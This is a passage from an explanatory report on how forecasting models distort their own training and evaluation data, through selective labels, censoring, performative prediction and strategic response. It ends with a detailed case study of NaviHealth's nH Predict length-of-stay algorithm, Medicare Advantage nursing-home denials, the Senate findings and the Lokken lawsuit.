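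When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on borrowers approved through the normal process, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. Reweighting did not help. A method that filled in probable outcomes for the rejected applicants reduced the error to 0.01. Using rejected applicants to improve the model itself helped much less, and Kozodoi and colleagues describe its potential as modest.

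*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes another method, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A researcher starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The researcher then uses the model to choose the riskiest of them to hypothetically detain, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares the two crime rates. The judges must handle similar cases and differ in leniency, so the method fails if they all apply the same cutoff.

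Companies that test AI systems can run into the same problem. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases high-scoring changes to a customer-support agent based on offline tests alone and runs live experiments only on the other changes. If the high-scoring changes stopped solving customers' problems, the data from those experiments could look the same as before.

### A forecast that shrinks with retraining

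When an insurer ends a stay early, the length of stay is still recorded, but it is shorter than the patient needed. The nursing-home patients in the earlier lognormal example need a median of 17 days and a mean of 19.3. If the insurer stops paying at the mean and everyone still there leaves that day, each recorded stay is min(T, c), the smaller of the stay the patient needs (T) and the cutoff (c). The average recorded stay is then 15.5 days. An analyst who compares the forecasts with the records will conclude that the model overestimates by almost four days, and will refit it.

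| Round | Payment stops on day | Patients who still need care | Average recorded stay (the next forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 40% | 15.5 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 58% | 13.6 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 67% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 73% | 11.7 |

New patients need as much care in round 4 as in round 1. The forecast falls because some patients leave before the cutoff and nobody leaves after it, so the average recorded stay is always below the cutoff. After ten refits the forecast is 9.3 days, and 88% of patients still need care at that point in their stay. In practice the forecast would probably fall more slowly, since analysts may keep older records in the data and some patients pay to stay longer.

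A refitted median stays at 17 days, because half of the patients leave by day 17 anyway and shortening the longer stays to 17 or 19.3 days doesn't change the middle value. For the same reason, an insurer that stops paying at the 80% quantile, about 26 days, will get 26 again when it refits that quantile.

But the median can still fall, and once it does, it can't rise again. If payment stops on day 16, more than half of the recorded stays are exactly 16 days long, so the new median is 16. If patients become sicker and need a median of 20 days, an insurer that stops paying on day 17 will still record a median of 17. The median can also fall by chance. If a small sample has a median of 16.5 days and the insurer adopts that as its cutoff, no later refit can produce a higher number.

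*Survival analysis*, a branch of statistics for partly observed durations, corrects some of this. It treats a stay that the insurer ended on day 19.3 as "at least 19.3 days". For each day, the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates what share of the patients still in care recover that day. Combining these shares gives the proportion who need care beyond any given day. With a cutoff of 19.3 days, the method still gives the median of 17 days and the rest of the distribution up to the cutoff.

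It can't recover how much longer the other 40% of patients needed. If they needed five more days on average, the true mean is 17.5 days, and if they needed 50 more, it is 35.5. An analyst can assume that lengths of stay follow a lognormal distribution and extrapolate from the shorter stays. That gives the right answer here because the assumption is true, but the analyst can't confirm that from the records. By the third round, when payment stops on day 13.6, the new records don't contain the median either.

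Survival methods also require the insurer to record why each stay ended. They assume that patients who lose cover on a given day would have needed as much further care as those who keep it. If the insurer grants extensions to the sickest patients, that assumption is false, and the methods will overestimate how long patients need care.

### Forecasts that change outcomes

In the retraining example, the cutoff changed the recorded stay but not the patient's need. Sometimes acting on a forecast also changes what the model is meant to forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely.

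They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes when an organisation acts on that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error for a person Z, its *performative risk* is its average error on the data that result from its own use:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data that result from its use gives the same model again. In symbols, θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises:

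E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Their biased-coin example can also be applied to loans, here with invented numbers. If the bank ignored the forecasts, half of the applicants would have a 70% chance of default and half a 30% chance. For every percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50%, the bank's response moves the actual default rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The first model forecasts 70% for the riskier group, but 74% of the group defaults. A refitted model forecasts 74%, and 74.8% defaults. Repeated refitting settles at a stable forecast of 75%, where the forecast equals the resulting default rate.

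The optimal forecast for that group is 83%, although only 77% would then default. This model is badly calibrated, but its average squared error is lower because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to forecast. "Optimal" refers only to the size of the errors, not to whether borrowers are better off. The nursing-home insurer could be perfectly accurate by forecasting that every patient will stay zero days and paying for none. That forecast is optimal and, for a refitted mean, it is also the only stable one.

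The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives two conditions under which repeated refitting converges to a single stable model. First, the error function must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards everywhere. Second, outcomes must not react too strongly to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) can be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, and ε must be less than γ/β, where γ is the minimum curvature of the error function and β limits how fast its slope can change. The nursing-home mean narrowly fails the second condition. There γ/β is 1, and ε is also 1 because, when the cutoff is close to zero, lowering it by a day shortens almost every stay by a day.

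If the error also changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This bound can still be large, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

A cutoff can keep a model's forecasts from settling, even after repeated refitting. Suppose a group of identical patients will all have a medical crisis unless they are treated, and a hospital treats them if their forecast risk is at least 50%. If the forecast is 100%, the hospital treats them all and nobody has a crisis. Refitted to those outcomes, the model forecasts 0%, so the hospital stops treating and everybody has a crisis. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that the forecasts can alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Real patients have different risks, so a small change to a model usually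 moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and the swings should be milder.

Developers could instead forecast what would happen if nobody used the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) finds that, under certain assumptions, such a forecast is stable under refitting, although it does not minimise performative risk, the model's expected error once people act on its forecasts. That may not matter much, since the model with the smallest errors can be bad for patients.

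Much of this work is theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues ran their experiments on real credit records, but they assumed a rule for how applicants would respond. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) review 84 works and use two medical examples to show how a forecast can make its own outcome more or less likely. A forecast of death is self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a forecast of readmission is self-negating if it leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

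### Harmful models that still pass their checks

A self-fulfilling forecast can harm patients while the model's measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though they benefit most from it because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

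Suppose that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and that 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of the other half, who keep their treatment, 70% survive. After the hospital adopts the model, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

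The proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic, a cutoff, and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps every patient and the hospital gives it to those with good forecasts, the AUC stays the same or rises. Whether patients are worse off depends on what the hospital did before. The table gives the results for a treatment that helps every patient.

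| Who receives treatment under the model | Who received it before | Change in AUC | Effect of adopting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Rises | Harmful |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Rises | Beneficial |
| Patients with poor forecasts | Everyone | Falls | Harmful |
| Patients with poor forecasts | No one | Falls | Beneficial |

A hospital that monitors only the AUC can't tell harmful cases from beneficial ones and might abandon a model that was saving lives.

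A calibration check would detect a change in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But a model that helps patients also loses calibration. The usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model, which would then forecast 20%. The hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% would survive. The model would then be performatively stable and would pass every later calibration check.

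The paper's simulations produced harmful models under ordinary treatment effects, and some of these models improved AUC by more than 0.1. The simulations don't measure how often hospitals use such models.

There is better evidence that doctors' own forecasts can be self-fulfilling. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 patients who were in a coma after doctors restarted their hearts. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Thirty-eight experts reviewed the cases and believed that 913 of those patients would have had some chance of recovery if life support had continued. These are opinions about what might have happened, and the chance may have been small. But any model trained on the records will count all 913 as deaths. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying patients whose life support continued, as Goetze, Rémi and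 colleagues (2026) did in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*.

### People who move across the cutoff

People who know a cutoff may change the information that goes into the model. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule f that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A second player, Contestant, starts with characteristics x and can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises:

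f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes characteristics only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original characteristics.

Suppose a lender wants to accept people with credit scores above 620, and applicants will pay to raise their scores by up to 20 points to get a loan. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 620, everyone who starts between 600 and 620 will pay to cross it. If it publishes a cutoff of 640 instead, only people who start above 620 will pay to reach it, so the lender accepts the people it wanted. However, an applicant who starts at 630 now has to pay to raise her score for a loan that the lender meant to give her anyway.

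Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of cost functions. For arbitrary costs, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They tested their approach on real spam from a Brazilian social network, but simulated how the spammers would react to the classifier. Their approach beat a standard classifier even when they had got the spammers' costs partly wrong.

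The model assumes that people know the rule, that both players know how much money or effort it takes to change one's characteristics, and that such changes do not affect the right decision. The last assumption fits Hardt and colleagues' example of parents who buy an attic full of unread books because a school uses the number of books at home to forecast success. It doesn't fit a borrower who raises her score by paying off debt, since she may have become a safer customer.

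American long-term care hospitals provide evidence from practice, although in this case the hospitals respond rather than the patients. Medicare pays them modest amounts early in a stay, then a large lump sum once the patient has stayed a set number of days, a threshold administrators called the "magic day". According to the slides for *Strategic Patient Discharge*, the average payment for the most common diagnosis in 2013 was $54,000 for a discharge the day before the threshold and $77,000 for one the day after.

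Medical Xpress (2015) describes a UCLA study of patients who needed long-term ventilation. Before the payment rule changed in 2002, discharges were spread evenly around the day that later became the threshold. In the following years, discharges spiked on that day and just after it, and few patients left earlier. Medical need is unlikely to explain this change. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues (2017) also found that hospitals timed discharges around the threshold, and that for-profit hospitals did so more often.

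According to the slides, Medicare sets this threshold at five-sixths of the previous year's geometric mean stay for the diagnosis, so when hospitals delay discharges to reach this year's threshold, they affect next year's.

### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

A model that helps doctors prevent bad outcomes can appear to be getting worse, because successful treatment makes its forecasts look too high. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis.

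*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) demonstrates the problem by adding simulated interventions to the records used to test a published hospital model. The AUC fell further when doctors intervened more often and when the treatment worked better, although the model itself was no worse. The paper's correction adds back the events that the alerts prevented. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of them have the event, and treatment prompted by the alerts prevents it in another 20. The observed share of correct alerts is 30%, but it would have been 50% without the extra treatment.

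The correction worked in simulations, but using it requires estimating the number 20 by comparing treated and untreated patients. That comparison assumes the two groups don't differ in unrecorded ways, which can't be tested with the data. The method also assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts.

A randomised trial avoids this assumption because patients in the control group show what happens without the intervention. Chen and colleagues also used data from the treated group, reweighting it to resemble data from untreated patients. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method identified the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

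Before deploying a model, an organisation can also test whether forecasts affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving people forecasts at random and comparing what happens to them. If the outcome occurs at rates α₀ and α₁ in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²), where s = α₀ + α₁ and d = α₀ − α₁

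Distinguishing a rate of 10% from 30% takes about 31 people per group, but distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 1,900, and 10% from 11% about 7,200. Tests of these sizes would detect the difference only about half the time, and reaching the conventional 80% would require about twice as many people. The method also assumes that a forecast affects everyone in the same way. If it helps some people and harms others, the average might not change. A hospital could also hardly justify giving doctors random forecasts of which patients will die.

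When researchers can't randomise, they can compare people just above a cutoff with people just below it, a design called *regression discontinuity*. Refitting complicates this, because earlier patients' outcomes change the model or cutoff applied to later ones. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) adapts the design by accounting for each patient's risk score before and after an update. The adapted design still assumes that patients and clinicians don't manipulate the inputs, which is doubtful if they know the cutoff and care which side of it the patient falls on.

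Updating a model also makes earlier trials of it out of date. *Just Trial Once* (2025) uses the results of a single trial to set bounds on the effects of later versions of a model. It assumes that, if the alert stays the same, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome for the patient. This is plausible when fewer false alarms lead staff to take alerts more seriously.

Most of these methods are of little use unless someone records how people responded to the forecasts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each student's chance of graduating on time. Liu and colleagues note that the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically collect data on what they did. If a student with a low score graduated, the department could not reliably tell whether the forecast was wrong or a teacher had stepped in.

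## Length-of-stay forecasts in US nursing-home coverage: documents and testimony

NaviHealth, the company behind the nursing-home algorithm, kept track of what its staff did with forecasts, which Wisconsin's education department did not. It told case managers to log every conversation about a patient's discharge date, and supervisors audited the logs. Few of these records are public. Most of what outsiders know comes from internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, their interviews with former employees, and a Senate investigation and a lawsuit that followed.

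### Private Medicare plans and post-acute care

Americans who qualify for Medicare can get it from a private insurer through *Medicare Advantage*. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. By 2023, more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, had such a plan, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

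*Post-acute care* is care after a hospital stay, often in a nursing home with daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, but only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can't in practice get it elsewhere. Within that limit, coverage depends on the patient's condition each day, not on how long she has stayed.

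An insurer that receives a fixed income from each member loses money on every extra day of a patient's stay, while a nursing home that charges by the day makes money. Ross and Herman report that for decades nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that patients did not need or never received.

Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, founded NaviHealth to reduce this spending. The company offered to manage the care of insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of the savings. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought NaviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. NaviHealth also works for Humana and many regional insurers.

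### How nH Predict works

NaviHealth's algorithm is called nH Predict. In one case that Ross and Herman describe, a case manager entered the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager answered the software's questions about how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read a newspaper and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes the software estimated a stay of 17 days.

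The software compares a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and abilities with those of 6 million past patients in NaviHealth's database. It uses the most similar cases to produce a six-page report with an estimated length of stay, a target discharge date, the likely hours of therapy and the help the patient may need at home. NaviHealth runs the software while the patient is in the hospital and again after she arrives at the nursing home.

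The estimated stay is a single number of days, often with a decimal place. If stays have the lognormal spread used in the earlier examples, a correct average of 16.6 days means half of similar patients need between about 10 and 21 days. NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate its forecasts are. It has said that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members and includes their location and "social vulnerability", but has declined to give further details of who is in it.

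### The Walter case

Frances Walter, 85, had a shattered shoulder, lived alone and was allergic to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for coverage repeatedly mentioned the forecast of a 16.6-day stay. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors cited the forecast again in concluding that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her medical notes from that month, June 2019, recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not go to the bathroom by herself.

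While contesting the decision, Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to continue her recovery. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. Walter died in December 2022.

If those three weeks directly followed day 17, Walter needed at least 38 days of care, more than double the forecast. That doesn't show the forecast was bad. With a correct average of 16.6 days and the same lognormal spread, about one similar patient in 35 would need 38 days or more. A company that handles thousands of patients should expect many cases like hers, and it can only recognise them by assessing each patient.

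Walter's case shows that a physician can make the final decision, as NaviHealth says its physicians do, and still use the forecast as a reason. But it provides little evidence about UnitedHealth, which did not own NaviHealth in 2019 and was not her insurer.

### From forecast to deadline

According to a training document that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers were to discuss the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient. They were to raise the date again 24 to 48 hours before the denial.

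NaviHealth also told staff to time their reviews of patients' progress so that patients could leave on the exact date in the forecast. UnitedHealth Group partly confirms this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The memorandum says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still medically necessary, but that the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgement. At each review, the coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a physician, and only the physician can refuse them.

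The forecast determines when a patient first risks losing her coverage, even if nobody uses it to decide whether she keeps it. A patient with a 12-day forecast may face a review a week before an equally sick patient with a 19-day forecast.

If a nursing home objected that a patient was not safe to leave, the training document suggested replying that the forecast already took severity into account. It included the line "Why would this patient be any different?" A NaviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is reasonable if staff act on the answer, but several former employees said supervisors did not. They also said case managers who repeatedly asked for extensions were questioned about whether they needed retraining.

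In 2021 employees complained internally that physicians were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told the Senate about a similar patient. The forecast stay was 13.2 days, but the doctor's prescription ran 16 days longer, and the plan did not pay for those days. The prescription was already better evidence of this patient's needs than an average of other people's stays.

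### The 1% target

NaviHealth also made the forecast a performance goal. Case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days in 2022 and within less than 1% in 2023. The limit applied to the combined days of all of a manager's patients. If the forecasts for ten patients came to 100 days, the 2023 limit allowed them about 101 days altogether. One patient could stay ten days past the forecast if the others left about ten days early in total.

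A manager can miss such a target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average and stays vary around them with a lognormal sigma of 0.5. The standard deviation of a single stay is then √(exp(0.5²) − 1), or 53% of the forecast. For the total of n patients with similar forecasts, it is 53%/√n, or 3.1% for 300 patients. An excess of 1% is a third of a standard deviation, so the total would exceed the forecast by 1% or more about 37% of the time.

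The case manager who entered the details of the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients on the list that day. If each patient stays about 19 days, the case manager would handle roughly 40 patients a month, or 500 a year.

| Patients in the total | Chance of going more than 3% over | Chance of going more than 1% over |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 43% |
| 300 | 16% | 37% |
| 500 | 11% | 33% |
| 7,700 | almost 0% | 5% |

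A manager with 300 patients who wanted a 95% chance of meeting the 1% target would have to get the average stay about 4% below the forecast. With an average forecast of 19.3 days, that means sending patients home three-quarters of a day earlier than forecast, on average.

The same target makes more sense for a whole company. Across 100,000 patients, the standard deviation of the total is only about 0.2%, so an excess of 1% would be good evidence that the forecasts were too low or that stays had become longer. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, but Ross and Herman found it in a document of one case manager's goals for 2023 and in a presentation of monthly results to a group of managers. Those managers met the target early in the year and exceeded it in the summer.

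The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home, and the 2022 document did not mention them. If NaviHealth had left them out before, including them would have lowered the total and made the target easier to meet.

The forecasts also seem to have been shorter than the stays patients would otherwise have had. If forecasts matched those stays on average, a manager with 300 patients could meet the 1% target 63% of the time without ending any stay early. Former case managers describe the target as much harder to meet than that. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that meeting it meant disregarding patients' needs, and that the company fired her for missing goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines.

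Such a gap may arise because the forecasts were too low for what patients needed, because nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary, or both. One case suggests the forecasts were too low. The algorithm allotted 20 days to a woman whose right side was paralysed after a stroke, when the average for severely impaired stroke patients is almost double that. But a single case can't establish a pattern, and the average stay may include unnecessary days.

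If missing a needed day of care is much worse than covering an unneeded one, using even a forecast that was right on average as the cutoff would end care too soon. The best cutoff would then be a higher quantile of the predicted length of stay.

### What a recorded stay measures

Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that "length of stay is not some biological variable." It depends on the patient's health, but also on whether relatives can help, whether she can get around at home and whether she can afford more days herself.

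Three hypothetical women have the same broken hip. One goes home on day 12 to a husband and a ground-floor flat. The other two each live alone up two flights of stairs. One of them leaves on day 25, and the other leaves on day 12, before she is ready, because her insurer has stopped paying. If all three stays are in the database, the one cut short makes the forecast shorter for the next woman who lives alone.

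The software can use living situation to distinguish the first woman from the other two. To distinguish the second from the third, it would also need data on why each stay ended. NaviHealth says its database includes providers' reports on patients' care and outcomes, but it has not explained how it treats stays that an insurer cut short. If NaviHealth retrains the model on stays the company itself shortened, the forecasts could get shorter with each retraining.

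### The company's case

UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care and describes the tool as a planning aid. A family that knows in the first week that a patient may be ready to leave around day 17 has time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find the patient somewhere else to live. Several of the former employees who criticised the company's use of the algorithm agreed that it helped them understand what patients were likely to need.

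UnitedHealth Group mainly argues that physicians make every decision to refuse coverage. It employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors, physicians with eight to 12 weeks of training in the job. Citing staff declarations, it says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It has also agreed to produce documents showing that the directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they refuse.

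NaviHealth defended the 1% target as one of several performance measures. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that supervisors looked into the reasons for a missed target, and that the company did not apply the target to individual patients' care or judge employees on it alone.

Overlong stays were also a problem. Spencer Perlman, a health-care analyst, criticised the use of algorithms "as gospel" but said waste in traditional Medicare was undeniable. A former care coordinator supported nH Predict because most patients want to go home, where they run less risk of infection. In 2022 Patrick Conway, the executive in charge of NaviHealth, and colleagues reported average savings of more than 20% for each episode of care. Some of those savings may have come from ending unnecessary care, but the figure doesn't show how much.

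Even if all of this is true, the forecast could still determine the outcome of many cases. A medical director sees a stay only if a coordinator refers it. A coordinator who is close to missing a target may refer a doubtful case on day 17 when she would otherwise have approved another week. The patient may then lose coverage, even though the coordinator hasn't refused it. How the company pays its physicians doesn't affect this, because the 1% target applied to the coordinators.

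The physicians' review protects patients only if it is thorough and independent. When staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later said that the company was unaware of the complaint and that it trained its reviewers to read every document. Experiments give better evidence than job descriptions of how often people depart from a score already in the file.

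### The "90% error rate"

The best-known figure about nH Predict is a 90% error rate. It comes from a lawsuit by the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients, who allege that UnitedHealth knew about the error rate (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

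On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980. Because of this selective-labels problem, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18%, if all the others were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the true share is likely below 90%.

The 0.2% figure is also doubtful. Ross and Herman report more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against Medicare Advantage plans that had ended rehabilitation services. If those appeals came from 0.2% of the affected patients, plans would have ended services more than 110 million times in a programme with about 30 million members. The share of patients who appeal when a plan ends their nursing-home cover must be much higher.

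A reversal rate also measures the quality of decisions to stop paying, not the accuracy of forecasts, and it depends on how far patients pursue their appeals. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a 15-day stay. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast end of her stay, leaving her with a bill of almost $40,000. She lost her first two appeals, including one to an outside reviewer. In November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her whole stay, but a reversal rate based only on the first two appeals would have counted her denial as correct.

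Winning an appeal may not help for long. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, and that another denial nearly always followed. If a patient who still qualifies has an 80% chance of winning each appeal, the chance of winning three in a row is 51%. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. The morning after he got home, his wife could barely wake him, and he spent three weeks in the hospital with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said repeated denials can be justified, for example when a patient who was waiting for a wheelchair ramp gets one.

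### Refused admissions

The official investigations produced better statistics, but mostly about the separate decision of whether to admit a patient to post-acute care. Insurers make this decision through *prior authorization*, in which a provider must ask for approval before treatment begins.

Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing homes was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. A presentation from January 2022 described a NaviHealth coordinator using nH Predict to find the best placement for a patient still in the hospital, so the tool had a role in admissions at that time.

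The timing doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, including a model that led to faster reviews and more refusals. The company's minutes attributed those refusals to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The subcommittee's staff did not separate the effects, and called the figures troubling whether they came from software or human discretion.

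In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports based on coverage requests from June 2024. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley summarised them in a letter to UnitedHealthcare for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). The company refused 66% of requests for admission to rehabilitation hospitals, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. It refused 12.9% of requests for nursing homes, close to its 12.6% in 2022. When patients or providers appealed the nursing-home refusals, it reversed 99.7% of them.

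NaviHealth's refusal rate for skilled care requested by people who already lived permanently in a nursing home was nearly 50% higher than that of other insurers, and more than three times its rate for other members. Ross and Herman reported that until November 2023 the company barred frontline staff from approving most of these requests and had them sent to physicians, who almost always refused, according to two people who had worked there. NaviHealth disputed that account and said it dropped the rule after an internal review. The inspector general's data are from seven months later, so the gap remained after the company dropped the rule.

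UnitedHealth Group states that it has never used nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, and that coordinators stopped using it for any prior authorization in May 2023. If that is right, the tool played no part in the refusals counted in the June 2024 figures. The figures are still evidence of how the company treats requests for expensive care, but they can't show whether it ends stays because patients have reached the forecast length of stay.

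### What Medicare's rules require

American law restricted blanket cutoffs long before nH Predict existed. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that a nursing-home patient has a right to "an individualized assessment of his need for daily physical therapy". The judge also ruled that the government could not let its claims contractors deny coverage under general rules that had no basis in law.

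Toby Edelman, a lawyer who has represented Medicare patients for decades, argues that NaviHealth's targets violate this ruling because an algorithm determines how many days a patient gets. NaviHealth replies that its physicians assess each patient individually. nH Predict gives different patients different forecasts, so it is less crude than a rule giving everyone with a broken hip 15 days. But its forecasts are based on other people's stays and are not assessments of whether a particular patient still needs therapy on a given day.

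In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, addressed the issue in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. Under this guidance, an insurer may use software to forecast a stay, but it may not end care based on the forecast alone. It must reassess the patient before sending notice, and it may stop paying only if she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care at that time. If she uses the fast-track appeal, the insurer must prove that its decision was correct and explain it in detail.

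An insurer that follows this guidance can't simply stop paying on a date fixed at admission. Walter's insurer would have had to show that she could manage without daily skilled care on day 17, regardless of the average stay for similar patients. The guidance still allows an insurer to schedule the reassessment for the forecast date. It also doesn't address staff targets, so a coordinator could reassess a patient as required while under pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

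When insurers break the rules, CMS can fine them or stop them from enrolling new members. Ross and Herman note that the fines are usually too small to matter to an insurer and that the agency rarely suspends enrolment.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota, and they want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

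In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that applies to every contract. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that the forecasts were inaccurate, and showing that many patients went home too soon might not be enough.

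The most important ruling since then is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the design and use of nH Predict, including any that show whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgement. The company had argued that records from before July 2019, when it started using the tool, were irrelevant. Elkins ordered it to produce records going back to 2017, because a change in practice after 2019 could be circumstantial evidence.

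UnitedHealth had also resisted releasing the performance measures for care coordinators, arguing that coordinators can't refuse care. Elkins found those documents directly relevant, so the plaintiffs should be able to see how the company used the 1% target. She did not require the company to hand over the source code or the data behind the model, which will make it hard for the plaintiffs' experts to test the forecasts themselves. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, adds that the company must name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. Elkins left the central dispute, whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage, for later in the case.

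UnitedHealth said it could not collect nearly nine years of records by the first deadline of 30 March, and Elkins gave it until 29 April (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The company later asked for more time again, and the plaintiffs did not object.

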